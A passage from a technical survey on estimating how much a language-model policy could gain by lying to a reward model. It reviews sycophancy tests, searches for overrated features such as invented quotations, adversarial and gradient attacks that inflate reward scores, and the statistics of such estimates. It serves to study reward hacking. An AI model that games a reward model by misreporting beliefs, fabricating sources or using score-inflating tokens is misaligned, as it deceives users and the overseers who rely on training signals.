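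Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026), in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, return to networks without a built-in guarantee, but verify them completely. They study auctions of a single item to bidders whose values are related, as when a painting's reputation affects what everyone will pay. By Myerson's result, honesty is optimal in such an auction if a winner who raises her bid while the others stay the same still wins, and if the winner pays the lowest bid that would have won.

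They train a very small network to choose the winner. An integer program then looks for a counterexample, meaning a bid that wins and a higher bid that loses against the same rival bids. If none exists, the proof covers every possible set of values, whereas each of Curry and colleagues' certificates covers only one. If the program finds one, training continues with a penalty for it, and the solver checks again. For networks that never pass, the auctioneer runs another integer program after the bids are in, to find the highest bid at which the tentative winner would have lost. That bid becomes the minimum price, and if she bid less, she does not get the item.

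Guo and colleagues compare revenue with an upper limit that no honest auction is likely to reach. With two bidders, their auctions fell short of it by 0.26 percent on average, compared with 2.7 percent for a version of RegretNet they had made exactly incentive compatible and 4.2 percent for a second-price auction with the best minimum price. With five bidders, the shortfalls were 0.87, 2.8 and 2.4 percent, so the corrected RegretNet did worse than the second-price auction. The network has to be small enough to verify, which turned out to be partly an advantage, because a very small network can't reproduce the fine irregularities that make the most profitable allocation vulnerable to misreporting.

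### From bids to text

Similar methods have been applied to language models in a setting where the report is still a number. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) studies people who tell an automated agent what they want, after which the agent acts for them. The most a person can gain by misreporting what she wants is the payoff from the best action she could get the agent to take, minus the payoff from the action it takes when she is honest.

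In one of Dube's examples, an agent may bid at most 40 percent of the value its user reports, in a first-price auction where the best bid is half her true value. Suppose she values the item at $80 and her rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100. If she reports $80, the agent bids $32 and her expected profit is $15.36. If she reports $100, it bids $40 and her expected profit is $16. The cap creates a $0.64 gain from lying, even though the best bid is still available. Dube ran language models from five providers under a similar cap and found that inflated reports did better than honest ones on every model. Calculating the gain exactly is intractable in general, so Dube estimates it from samples.

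A reward model that scores text lacks much of what makes these measurements possible. An answer of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 is one of about 10⁴⁷⁰ possibilities, so a grid search is infeasible. Grids and safety margins also depend on similar reports earning similar payoffs, apart from a limited number of jumps, but adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning. Gradient ascent is difficult too, because it relies on small changes, such as raising a bid from 0.50 to 0.51, and there is no similarly small step from "safe" towards "dangerous".

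Auction researchers can also draw as many true values as they like. Curry and colleagues generated 600,000 sets and knew the truthful report for each, because the truthful bid is the value itself. For a policy, an evaluator must first run the belief checks described earlier and then find the best honest answer. The policy's beliefs also change during training, so a sample taken at the start may not represent the policy later. But if the reward model gives each answer a fixed score, the evaluator has no rival bids to average over, and the only sampling error comes from the choice of prompts.

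Menus don't solve this problem. They work in auctions because bidders want different things, so each bidder picks the option meant for her. If a menu listed answers with fixed rewards, every policy would pick the answer with the highest reward, whatever it believed.

Certificates are the hardest of these to obtain for a large reward model. Curry and colleagues needed more than two minutes on average to certify one set of values for two bidders and three items, with a network that is tiny by current standards. A large reward model has billions of weights, and its attention layers repeatedly multiply together quantities that depend on the text. Multiplication of this kind slowed Curry and colleagues' solver even though it appeared only in the payment.

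## Searching reward models for misreports that pay

An evaluator cannot try every text answer or certify the best one, so they have to search for dishonest answers that a reward model overrates. Researchers have built several kinds of search for faults in reward models, but most look for any bad answer with a high score, and many bad answers are not dishonest. Most also report how often the search succeeds, rather than how much more reward a dishonest answer gets than an honest one.

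### Fixed tests of known faults

The simplest search tests for faults that researchers have listed in advance. For each fault, they write pairs of answers that differ in that fault and count how often the reward model prefers the faulty one. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Bias After Another* for five open reward models: four recent ones with strong results on a public leaderboard, and an older one called DeBERTa.

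Their length test used school mathematics problems, each with a correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer that was almost three times as long. DeBERTa gave the padded answers higher scores. Several newer models gave them lower scores, so a short wrong answer could score higher than a long correct one. Both faults can distort the truthful baseline, though neither rewards lying.

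The confidence test comes closer to misreporting. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. All five models preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same wrong answer with the hedge. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over an incorrect one by an average of 22.6 percent. If the evaluator knew that a policy was unsure of its answer, the difference in reward between the flat and hedged versions would be a gain from misreporting. But that gain would be relative to this particular hedge, and a better-written one might lose less reward.

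In a second confidence test, they added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. A good reward model would favour high confidence for right answers and low confidence for wrong ones. The favoured label had little to do with whether the answer was right, with a correlation of 0.35 for the best model and about zero for DeBERTa.

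To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to the user's question. They kept only questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest when there was no suggestion.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 100% |
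| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

The first column should be zero. These rates don't show the size of the gains, but anyone with the scores could calculate it. The choice of questions is a harder problem. Fein and colleagues selected questions by whether the reward model can answer them, not whether a particular policy can. This excludes questions that the policy can answer and the reward model can't. A policy may have most to gain by agreeing with the user on those questions.

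Fein and colleagues reduced the penalty for hedging by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal activity. The same method failed for sycophancy because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

*HARVE* (2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a newer fixed test that covers more kinds of fault. Each of its 1,203 pairs matches a good answer with one written to exploit a reward model. Some of the bad answers cite fake authorities or drop caveats to please the user, which are plausible misreports. Others answer the wrong question or leave out a step of reasoning, which can happen without dishonesty. An evaluator would have to separate the two groups before computing the gains from misreporting, and the results would cover only the kinds of lie included in the set.

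### Language models that propose faults

A language model can write the list instead. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, search for features of an answer that a reward model likes and a more capable judge dislikes. They measure how much the reward model likes a feature by

Bias = average of [r(answer with the feature) − r(same answer without it)]

The search needs only the reward model's scores, not its weights. It starts from 20 topics, such as medical advice and questions about events that never happened. Six open language models answer prompts on each topic, and the reward model scores their answers. Another language model compares high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and proposes features that might explain the difference. An editing model then adds each feature to existing answers, changing as little else as it can, and the reward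 model and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compare the versions. The search keeps the features that best combine high reward with low approval from the judge, and a language model writes four variations on each for the next round. After five rounds, the remaining features must pass the same comparison on new prompts with three different editing models.

Wang and colleagues ran this search on Skywork-V2-8B, listed as Skywork-Llama-8B in the table above. They found 17 candidate faults in 7 of the 20 topics and confirmed 10 of them on a further set of unseen prompts. The oddest was a preference for three spaces between words. It developed from an earlier candidate, "minor spelling or typographical errors", which lowered the reward by 0.40. Later rounds changed this to doubled words, which lowered the reward further, and then to extra spacing, which raised it by 0.91.

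Several candidates were closer to lies, such as claiming to have run a search, claiming to learn continuously from conversations, and quoting a named official without a source. In one example of the last kind, a model had written that it could not verify whether an update to Elden Ring let PlayStation and PC users play together. The editing model added an invented statement from the game's developer.

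This led Wang and colleagues to test a broader feature, inventing specific details about a fictitious event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the invented version only 16 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 2.52 means labellers would choose the invented version about 93 percent of the time.

This result is the closest in these searches to a gain from misreporting. The editing models had instructions to make things up, each rewrite was compared with a similar answer, and the result is in units of reward. But it is an average over rewrites, while epsilon depends on the best one. The comparison answers were also whatever the six models happened to write, often just a refusal to confirm anything. An honest answer that explained why the event probably never happened, and where to check, might close much of the 2.52 gap.

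Wang and colleagues also tested whether several rounds of search work better than one large batch of guesses, which they call best-of-N. They gave three versions of the search 320 candidate features each, spread over one, three or five rounds. Five rounds did best and one did worst. They ran each version only once, and only six topics produced any results, so they call for more runs before drawing firm conclusions.

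To see what the search might miss, they planted faults in a reward model and checked whether the language model that proposes features in the first step would name them. The planted features were opening with a word such as "Sure", using section headers and using lists. One copy of the reward model gave a bonus for the feature, another subtracted the same amount, and both had random noise added to their scores. The language model could still name the feature when the bonus was small compared with the noise. It did much worse when nearly all or nearly none of the sampled answers had the feature.

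That second result matters for misreports because the first step is unlikely to propose a lie that the models supplying the answers never tell. Some of the answers should therefore come from models instructed to lie. The planting method could also test a search for misreports directly. An evaluator could add 2 points to the score of every answer that contains an invented citation, then check whether the search finds the lie and reports the right gain.

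*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) applies a similar comparison during training. A language model compares higher- and lower-scored answers and describes flaws that the reward model is rewarding, which then become penalties. The answers come from the policy in training, so the search follows that policy as it changes. The flaws are not limited to dishonesty.

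Adding a feature to an answer can accidentally change other things. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by testing each proposed explanation with two edits. An explainer language model reads two answers to the same prompt and names a behaviour that might account for the difference in their scores. An editing model adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes only if adding the behaviour raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward. He and colleagues train the explainer to prefer explanations that pass.

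Most explanations that sound plausible fail. Of GPT-4o's explanations, 35 to 38 percent passed, depending on the reward model, and smaller models reached 38 to 48 percent after training. A language model's explanation of why an answer scored well is therefore only a hypothesis until someone edits the answer and scores it again.

For one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues list six suspected faults. Four concern style or scope, such as padding and formal language. The other two, which concern confidence, are firmer wording and precise statements of uncertainty, such as adding "with roughly 80–90% confidence" to a forecast. If the policy has no basis for those numbers, it is misreporting its confidence while appearing candid.

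The two-way test would suit misreports well. An evaluator could insert a lie into an honest answer, remove the same lie from a dishonest one, and record the direction and size of both changes in reward. If inserting the lie raises the reward by 1.5 and removing it lowers the reward by 0.2, most of the lie's effect on the reward depends on the surrounding text.

### Training an adversary

Editing existing answers keeps the search close to text that models already write. Reinforcement learning can move further away. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a language model to produce answers that one reward model scores high and another scores low. Their method, Adv-RM, needs a target reward model r₁, a second reward model r₂, and a set of prompts. The adversary's reward for an answer y is

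r₁(y) − λ r₂(y) if r₁(y) is above T
r₁(y) − C otherwise

T is the average score that the target gives to the starting model's answers to the same prompt. The constant C makes any answer below T worse for the adversary than any answer above it. Bukharin and colleagues try values of λ from 8 to 12, so the adversary gains more by lowering the second score than by raising the first. They reason that an answer on which two reward models disagree so strongly is probably unlike anything in the models' training data, and probably bad. They keep the answers from the adversary's training that score above T and on which the two models disagree unusually strongly.

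Researchers attacked three leading reward models and asked judges to compare the adversary's answers with others that the reward model under attack had scored lower. An attack succeeded if the judge thought the adversary's answer was worse.

| Target | Example of what it overrated | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
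| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | No punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

By comparison, policies trained against the same reward models for three times the best number of steps succeeded 18 to 24 percent of the time with human judges. The adversary's success depends heavily on how its reward is designed. In a simulated setting with a stricter definition of success, Adv-RM succeeded 93 percent of the time. Weighting the two reward models equally reduced this to 16 percent, and removing the threshold T reduced it to zero.

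None of the faults in the table is a misreport, since neither gibberish nor missing punctuation is a false claim. The method also tends to steer the adversary away from lies, because it gets little reward for an answer that both reward models score highly. A persuasive lie may be such an answer, especially if the people who labelled the models' training data shared the same misconception. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss faults that all the reward models share.

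A search for misreports would replace the second reward model with a check for dishonesty:

r(y) if the checker finds that y contradicts the policy's belief
−C otherwise

where C is large enough that an answer which fails the check never pays. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) provides a precedent. A process reward model scores the individual steps of a solution instead of the whole answer. In that method, a generator changes a correct step into an incorrect one and tries to make the reward model accept it, while a separate label records whether the new step is really wrong. Such a label is enough to identify a misreport when the policy believes the correct answer.

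An adversary trained against a checker will also learn to fool it. The adversary might write an honest answer so confusingly that the checker marks it as a lie. A different checker or a person therefore has to confirm the final answers.

### Steering generation with the reward model

Bukharin and colleagues needed about 12 hours on 16 processors to train one adversary. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model to steer another language model as it writes. They search for clearly good answers that the reward model scores low and clearly bad answers that it scores high.

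To find bad answers with high scores, they first train a model on preference data with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write answers people would reject. This model proposes its most likely next tokens, and the search picks the one with the highest value of

r(answer so far plus the token) + α log P(token)

where P is the probability that the model gives the token. The second term keeps the text readable, and α sets its weight. The search repeats this until the answer is complete. To find good answers with low scores, they start from a normally trained model and steer it towards low rewards instead. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 check whether the results really are good or bad.

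Pathmanathan and Huang tested the method on two sets of preferences about helpful and harmful answers. It was better than random edits, and better than edits based on a list of attributes, at finding good answers that the reward model underrated, but only about as good at finding bad answers that the model overrated. The second result is the relevant one here, because a misreport that raises the reward is an overrated answer.

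To measure a gain from misreporting, an evaluator would start from a model instructed to lie about a particular question, because a model trained on reversed preferences may write answers that are harmful but honest. The evaluator would also have to run the same steering from a model instructed to be honest. Another weakness is that the search uses reward models to score fragments, although they are trained on complete answers. Pathmanathan and Huang note that this shortcut is theoretically imperfect. The search could discard a lie that raises the reward only once the last sentence is written.

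*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) uses the gradient of the reward, much as RegretNet's search does with bids. Words can't be changed in small steps, so the search starts with weighted mixtures of all the tokens in the vocabulary. It follows the gradient to mixtures that score higher, and gradually forces each mixture to become a single token. This requires access to the reward model's weights, and the resulting text is not natural.

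With up to 100 such tokens added to flawed solutions of competition mathematics problems, the average score from a process reward model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 0.24 to 0.95. The same tokens raised its scores on new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. Scores from a seven-billion-parameter model in the same family rose only from 0.29 to 0.35, and scores from a third model, by another developer, fell from 0.66 to 0.44 with 100 tokens.

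These figures compare the scores of flawed solutions with and without the extra tokens. The tokens might raise a correct solution's score just as much, in which case a policy could get the higher reward without giving a wrong answer. Measuring the gain from misreporting would require optimising tokens for both flawed and correct solutions, then comparing the highest-scoring of each on problems where the policy knew the right answer.

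### A search aimed at epsilon

These methods provide most of what is needed for a search that measures the gain itself. For a given policy and reward model r, the search could work as follows.

1. Choose questions with known answers. Ask the policy each question many times under a neutral prompt, and keep those it almost always answers correctly. Treat that answer as its belief.
2. Collect starting answers to each question from a model with instructions to be honest and from the same model with instructions to contradict the belief.
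3. Improve both sets against r, using the same method, the same number of reward-model scores and the same limits on length.
4. Give the highest-scoring answers to a checker that took no part in the search and can't see the rewards. Have it sort them into honest, dishonest and unclear. Discard the unclear ones and move any answer that is in the wrong set.
5. Score the best answer in each set again.
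6. For each question, report the difference

Estimated gain = r(best dishonest answer) − r(best honest answer)

together with its scale and the number of scores the search used.

The first step is a belief check like those described earlier, so it provides only indirect evidence. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that developers usually lack precise access to what an AI system believes. Using only questions with known answers also leaves out questions that nobody can check, where a misreport would be hardest to catch.

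The third step could use any of the methods above. A language model could propose kinds of lie, such as the invented quotation, and an editing model could add them to answers. Steering could then refine the wording, or reinforcement learning could train one adversary to lie and another to tell the truth. Most importantly, the searches for honest and dishonest answers should get equal effort. Suppose a reward model's scores for honest and dishonest answers to a question follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 100 dishonest answers will score about 2.5 above the average, so it appears to gain 2.5 over one typical honest answer, although the reward model doesn't favour lying. Its average gain over the best of 100 honest answers is zero. In an auction, a weak search can only underestimate the gain, but with text, a weak search for honest answers can also make the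 estimate too high.

The check in step 4 can reverse a result. Suppose a user says that Jupiter has the most moons, and the policy has learned that Saturn does. The best answer from the honest search scores 4.1 and the best from the dishonest search scores 4.6, so lying appears to raise the score by 0.5. But the checker finds that the second answer first agrees that Jupiter long held the record and then says that Saturn has overtaken it. That answer is honest, so it becomes the new baseline. If the best real lie scores 4.3, it falls 0.3 below that baseline, and the search has found no misreport that scores higher than the truth.

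Rescoring the winning answers matters most when the reward varies between attempts, as it can when a language model acts as judge. An answer may have won because of a lucky score, and rescoring removes that advantage. A fixed reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so rescoring only confirms that the search scored the complete answer in the form that training would use. If the search has found a general strategy, such as inventing a quotation, testing it on new questions is better than rescoring. Wang and colleagues and Tiwari and colleagues both tested their findings this way.

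The estimate of epsilon for this policy's beliefs on those questions is the largest gain on any one question, or zero if every difference is negative. It should appear both in units of reward and on one of the scales described earlier, such as standard deviations of the policy's ordinary rewards or the Bradley-Terry probability.

No published study appears to report this quantity for a reward model, so the procedure combines published parts and is not an established method. Researchers who have defined epsilon for RLHF have applied it to people. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses it to limit how much a human labeller can gain by misstating preferences. It does not address how much a policy can gain from the finished reward model.

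*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) comes closer by reporting the probability that a reward model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen deceptive answer that a lie detector missed than to a randomly chosen honest one. Like the other success rates, this probability doesn't measure the size of the gain. It could be low even if one rare lie scored far higher than any honest answer.

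*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a way to check, before training, whether a reward based on verifiable answers will teach a model to make claims it can't support. The check predicts whether bluffing will develop, but doesn't measure how much reward the best bluff would get. The paper tested it with small open models on a synthetic task, a coding task and school mathematics, but not on the open-ended questions for which developers most need reward models.

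## How reliable the estimates are

An estimate of epsilon for text depends on two searches, one for the dishonest answer that earns the most reward and one for the honest answer that does. Missing the best dishonest answer lowers the estimate, and missing the best honest answer raises it.

### Two incomplete searches

Let d be the amount by which the best lie found scores below the best lie that exists, and let h be the same shortfall for honest answers. Then

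Estimated gain = true gain + h − d

The estimated gain from misreporting is too low if the search misses the best misreport, and too high if it misses the best honest answer. In an auction, the evaluator knows the truthful bid, so the second error is zero and the estimate is a lower limit on the true gain. With text, the evaluator has to search for the best honest answer too, so the estimate can exceed the true gain. Suppose the best lie earns a reward of 5.0 and the best honest answer earns 4.8, for a true gain of 0.2. If the best lie the evaluator finds earns 4.7 and the best honest answer it finds earns 4.1, the estimate is 0.6, three times the true gain, even though the evaluator missed the best lie.

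Both shortfalls can be large, because the answers that matter may be rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 percent of the requests when it answered each one once, and complied at least once with 74.0 percent when it answered each one 10,000 times. The ranking of two of the models reversed after 1,000 answers per request. These were harmful answers, not lies, but a comparison of two reward models by epsilon could also reverse with more answers.

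The shortfalls can differ even when both sides get equal effort. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used several leading reward models to score 10,000 answers to each of a large set of mathematics and programming problems. Correct answers had higher average rewards, but the rewards of incorrect answers often varied more. When they did, the answer with the highest reward tended to be correct in a small sample but incorrect in a very large one.

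The best honest answer can outscore the best lie in a small sample but fall behind it in a larger one. Suppose rewards are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for honest answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.4 for dishonest ones. With ten answers from each group, the best lie scores on average 0.38 below the best honest answer. With 100 they are level, with 1,000 the best lie is ahead by 0.30, and with 10,000 it is ahead by 0.54. An evaluator who sampled only ten from each group would conclude that this reward favours honesty.

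Yano and colleagues give a formula for where the two sides cross:

n* = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

The formula gives 23 answers here, but the true figure is about 100, because the formula relies on an approximation that overstates how good the best of a small sample is. The estimate is presented as a rough scale, not an exact turning point.

### Lucky scores

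When scores vary between attempts or between samples of prompts, picking the best of many misreports also overstates the gain. Suppose an evaluator tries 1,000 misreports that gain nothing and measures each gain with a standard error of 0.1. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best misreport will appear to gain about 0.32. If the evaluator scores it again on fresh samples, its measured gain will be zero on average.

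Usually some misreports really are better than others, and then only part of the apparent gain is luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the size of that part for systems that repeatedly adopt the best-scoring of several proposed changes:

Overstatement = share of variance due to noise × σ × κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains and κ is the expected maximum of that many standard bell-curve draws. If half the variance among the 1,000 misreports is real and the noise is still 0.1, then σ is 0.14. The winner appears to be 0.46 above the average misreport and is really 0.23 above it.

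Keeping only the misreports that appear to gain also makes the estimates too high, even with a single candidate. A misreport that actually loses 0.1, measured with a standard error of 0.1, will appear to gain about 16 percent of the time. In those cases the measurement is too high by 0.15 on average, so the loss is recorded as a gain of about 0.05.

Epsilon is the largest gain on any question, so estimating it means selecting a question as well as an answer. Suppose each of 200 questions has one honest and one dishonest answer of equal worth, and every score has a standard error of 0.1. The largest measured gain will be about 0.39, although the true gain is zero. The evaluator therefore has to choose both the question and the answer before drawing the fresh samples. If noise raises the score of the answer chosen as the best honest one, the truthful baseline will be too high and the estimated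 gain too low.

Model leaderboards have the same bias. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates it by repeatedly resampling the test questions and re-ranking the models, and in one example finds that luck had inflated a score by 0.9 percentage points. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for systems that search for the best prompt, which would also suit a search for misreports. They stop the search, freeze a shortlist, and split a separate set of questions in two. They use one part to decide which candidates to favour and the other to measure how well those candidates do. They repeat this over many splits and report the result for each search budget, with a confidence interval. In their experiments, the procedure sometimes changed the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt beat the default.

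Fresh samples remove errors due to chance, but not errors that persist from sample to sample. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated matching refugees to cities, with outcomes set so that no method could beat random assignment. A common evaluation method, which uses a statistical model to predict who would have found work in a different city, still produced estimated employment gains of around 60 percent. Bastani and colleagues show that fitting a second model on separate data doesn't solve this, because both models can be wrong in the same direction.

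Whether a persistent error makes epsilon wrong depends on its source. If the reward model overrates a certain lie every time, the gain is real, because training would reward that lie too. But a checker that mislabels a certain kind of answer every time can create an apparent gain that doesn't exist, and rescoring will not reveal the mistake.

### Mislabelled answers

Mislabeling a single answer can reverse the sign of the estimated gain from lying. Suppose a question's two best lies score 5.0 and 4.7 and its best honest answer scores 4.5, so the true gain is 0.5. If the checker labels the best lie as honest, that lie becomes the baseline, and the estimate falls to 4.7 − 5.0 = −0.3. Conversely, if the two best honest answers score 5.0 and 4.7 and the best lie scores 4.5, lying loses 0.5, but it appears to gain 0.3 when the checker labels the top honest answer as a lie. A mistake about the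 policy's belief causes a larger error. On a yes-or-no question, it reverses every label, which turns a gain of 0.5 into a loss of 0.5.

Searching makes such mistakes more likely, because it produces unusual answers and selects among them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that came from attacks on language models and that one automated judge had marked as harmful. Other automated judges had agreed well with people in earlier tests on more ordinary answers, but they did little better than chance on these. An attack that generates many answers and keeps the one a judge scores as most harmful was selecting the judge's false alarms. In one comparison, this attack appeared to be the most successful, but it was the least successful after the false alarms were corrected for. The judges were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong, so a second automated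 checker offers limited protection.

The correction in that study multiplies an attack's success rate by the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful. This works for a rate but not for a maximum, which depends on whether one particular answer is a lie. People therefore need to read the highest-scoring answers on both sides. If each answer flagged as dishonest has a 50 percent chance of being a lie, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the top five is a lie is 97 percent. The evaluator should then calculate the gain from the highest-scoring lie that the readers confirm.

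### Checking the search

An evaluator can test a search by planting misreports whose gain is known, much as Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy planted features, and counting how many the search finds. If it finds all of 20 randomly chosen misreports, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that it misses at most 14 percent of misreports of that kind. The result doesn't extend to kinds that weren't planted.

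The planted gains should vary in size, because a search for misreports might find every gain of 2 points and miss most gains of 0.2. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, similarly used synthetic data with known answers to test a method for detecting differences between score distributions. The method detected only about 46 percent of differences at the smallest size Zhou considered worth reporting, and about 80 percent at one and a half times that size.

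One of the planted gains should be zero, as in the refugee simulation. The evaluator could divide a set of honest answers at random, label one half dishonest and run the whole procedure on both. Neither half has a real advantage, so a consistent gain would indicate a bias in the selection or scoring. This test would not detect a checker's mistakes, because it assigns the labels at random.

Plotting the gain against search effort can show that a search stopped too early, with the best lie still improving when the budget ran out. The evaluator should plot the honest and dishonest scores separately, because the gap between them can stay level while both are still rising.

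A curve that has levelled off is much weaker evidence. Even for normally distributed rewards, going from 1,000 to 10,000 answers raises the best score by 0.61 standard deviations, and going to 100,000 adds another 0.54, yet most of the curve looks flat on a linear effort axis. A logarithmic axis fixes this, but the search can still miss a separate, rare kind of lie. If a lie that gains 5 points turns up once in a million answers, a search of 10,000 will miss it 99 percent of the time, and the curve will show no sign of it. A gradient search stuck at a local peak also produces a flat curve.

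Repeating the search with a different method can reveal what the first search missed. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy searched one Skywork reward model only for features that a language model could describe. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) reports a search of the same reward model that was not restricted to readable language. It found nonsense that outscored GPT-5's reference answers in 97.6 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the version of the method. Gibberish is not a misreport, but the result shows how much a search limited to readable text can miss.

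Evaluations of defences against misuse have the same problem. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-examined 12 defences with attacks that were adapted to each one and used far more computation than the original evaluations. The reported attack success rates had originally been near zero for most of the defences, but the stronger attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

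When two methods both find profitable lies, the overlap between their results gives a rough estimate of how many remain unfound. Suppose one method finds 20 kinds of lie, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second method found half of the first method's 20, so if the two are independent, it has probably found about half of all kinds, which makes the total about 30. Together the methods have found 25, so about five are missing. But methods that tend to miss the same lies will overlap more than independent ones, and the estimate will be too low. The estimate also doesn't measure how much each kind of lie gains, so one of the missing five could have the largest gain.

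An estimate also goes out of date when training changes the policy, which may then hold different beliefs and write answers that the first search did not cover. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found quick changes in a related measure, the attack success rate, which fell from 5.76 percent with Opus 4.8 to 2.72 percent with Fable 5, then rose to 8.19 percent with a minor update to Fable 5. Measuring again at intervals during training can show that an early estimate has not become badly wrong, but only up to the latest measurement.

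Part of Fable 5's apparent robustness came from declining to engage with requests. Searches for misreports have a similar weakness, because they usually depend on a model told to lie. If that model refuses most of the time, the estimated gain will be low because the search had few lies to score. An evaluator should count the refusals and, if there are many, use another model to write the lies.

### Forecasting rare extremes

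An evaluator who can test only 1,000 prompts may want to know the largest gain that 100,000 would reveal. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a method for the similar problem of predicting whether a model that behaves well in testing will misbehave when it receives many more queries. They start from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability provides information even about queries that have never produced the behaviour in a test.

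Jones and colleagues then convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that under fairly general conditions the highest scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

For example, suppose the highest elicitation probability, p, is about one in nine million among 100 queries and about one in 3,000 among 1,000 queries. The value of −log p has halved, from 16 to 8. If it halves again with every tenfold increase in the number of queries, the highest probability will be about 2 percent among 10,000 queries and about 14 percent among 100,000. A behaviour that testers would almost certainly never see could become easy to produce with a later query.

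Jones and colleagues tested the method on several Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. That share was 72 percent across all the sizes they tried in their main experiment. The typical error was still a factor of about 50 because some forecasts were far off. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits one curve to all the queries. Underestimates are the more dangerous error here because they give false reassurance.

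To forecast epsilon, the evaluator would replace the probabilities with gains, fit a line to the ten largest and extend it. Gains would need a different formula, because this one is for numbers between 0 and 1. Each of the ten gains would also come from a search, so every error described above would carry over to the forecast. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase, and they assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Prompts from a new group of users, or prompts designed to reward lying, would violate that assumption.

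Other methods estimate how often a policy would produce a rare answer. Angell and colleagues alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, then give each of its answers a weight equal to

probability under the original model / probability under the altered copy

If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular answer, each occurrence counts as a thousandth. This weighting matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. An evaluator could use it to estimate how often a policy would write a lie that gains more than, say, 2 points. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) instead makes a few attempts at each query, fits a curve to how the success rate varies between queries, and uses the curve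 to predict the result of many more attempts.

All of these methods predict what more sampling would find, but not what an optimiser would find, because an optimiser moves towards answers that the original policy almost never produces. Jones and colleagues discuss optimisation as an alternative, but note that it can find behaviour too rare ever to occur in practice and can miss other behaviour by searching in the wrong place.

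### Heavy tails

Extrapolation is riskiest when the rewards have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Going from 1,000 samples to a million raises the expected maximum of draws from a standard bell curve by about half, from 3.2 to 4.9. If the chance of exceeding t falls as 1/t², the typical maximum grows about 32-fold. A line fitted on the assumption of a lighter tail would therefore greatly underestimate the maximum, and the sample may contain too few extreme values to reveal the mistake.

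Such extremes can matter even when training penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point. The usual penalty is based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have shifted. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors in the reward have a heavy tail, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence, while being no more useful than the original policy.

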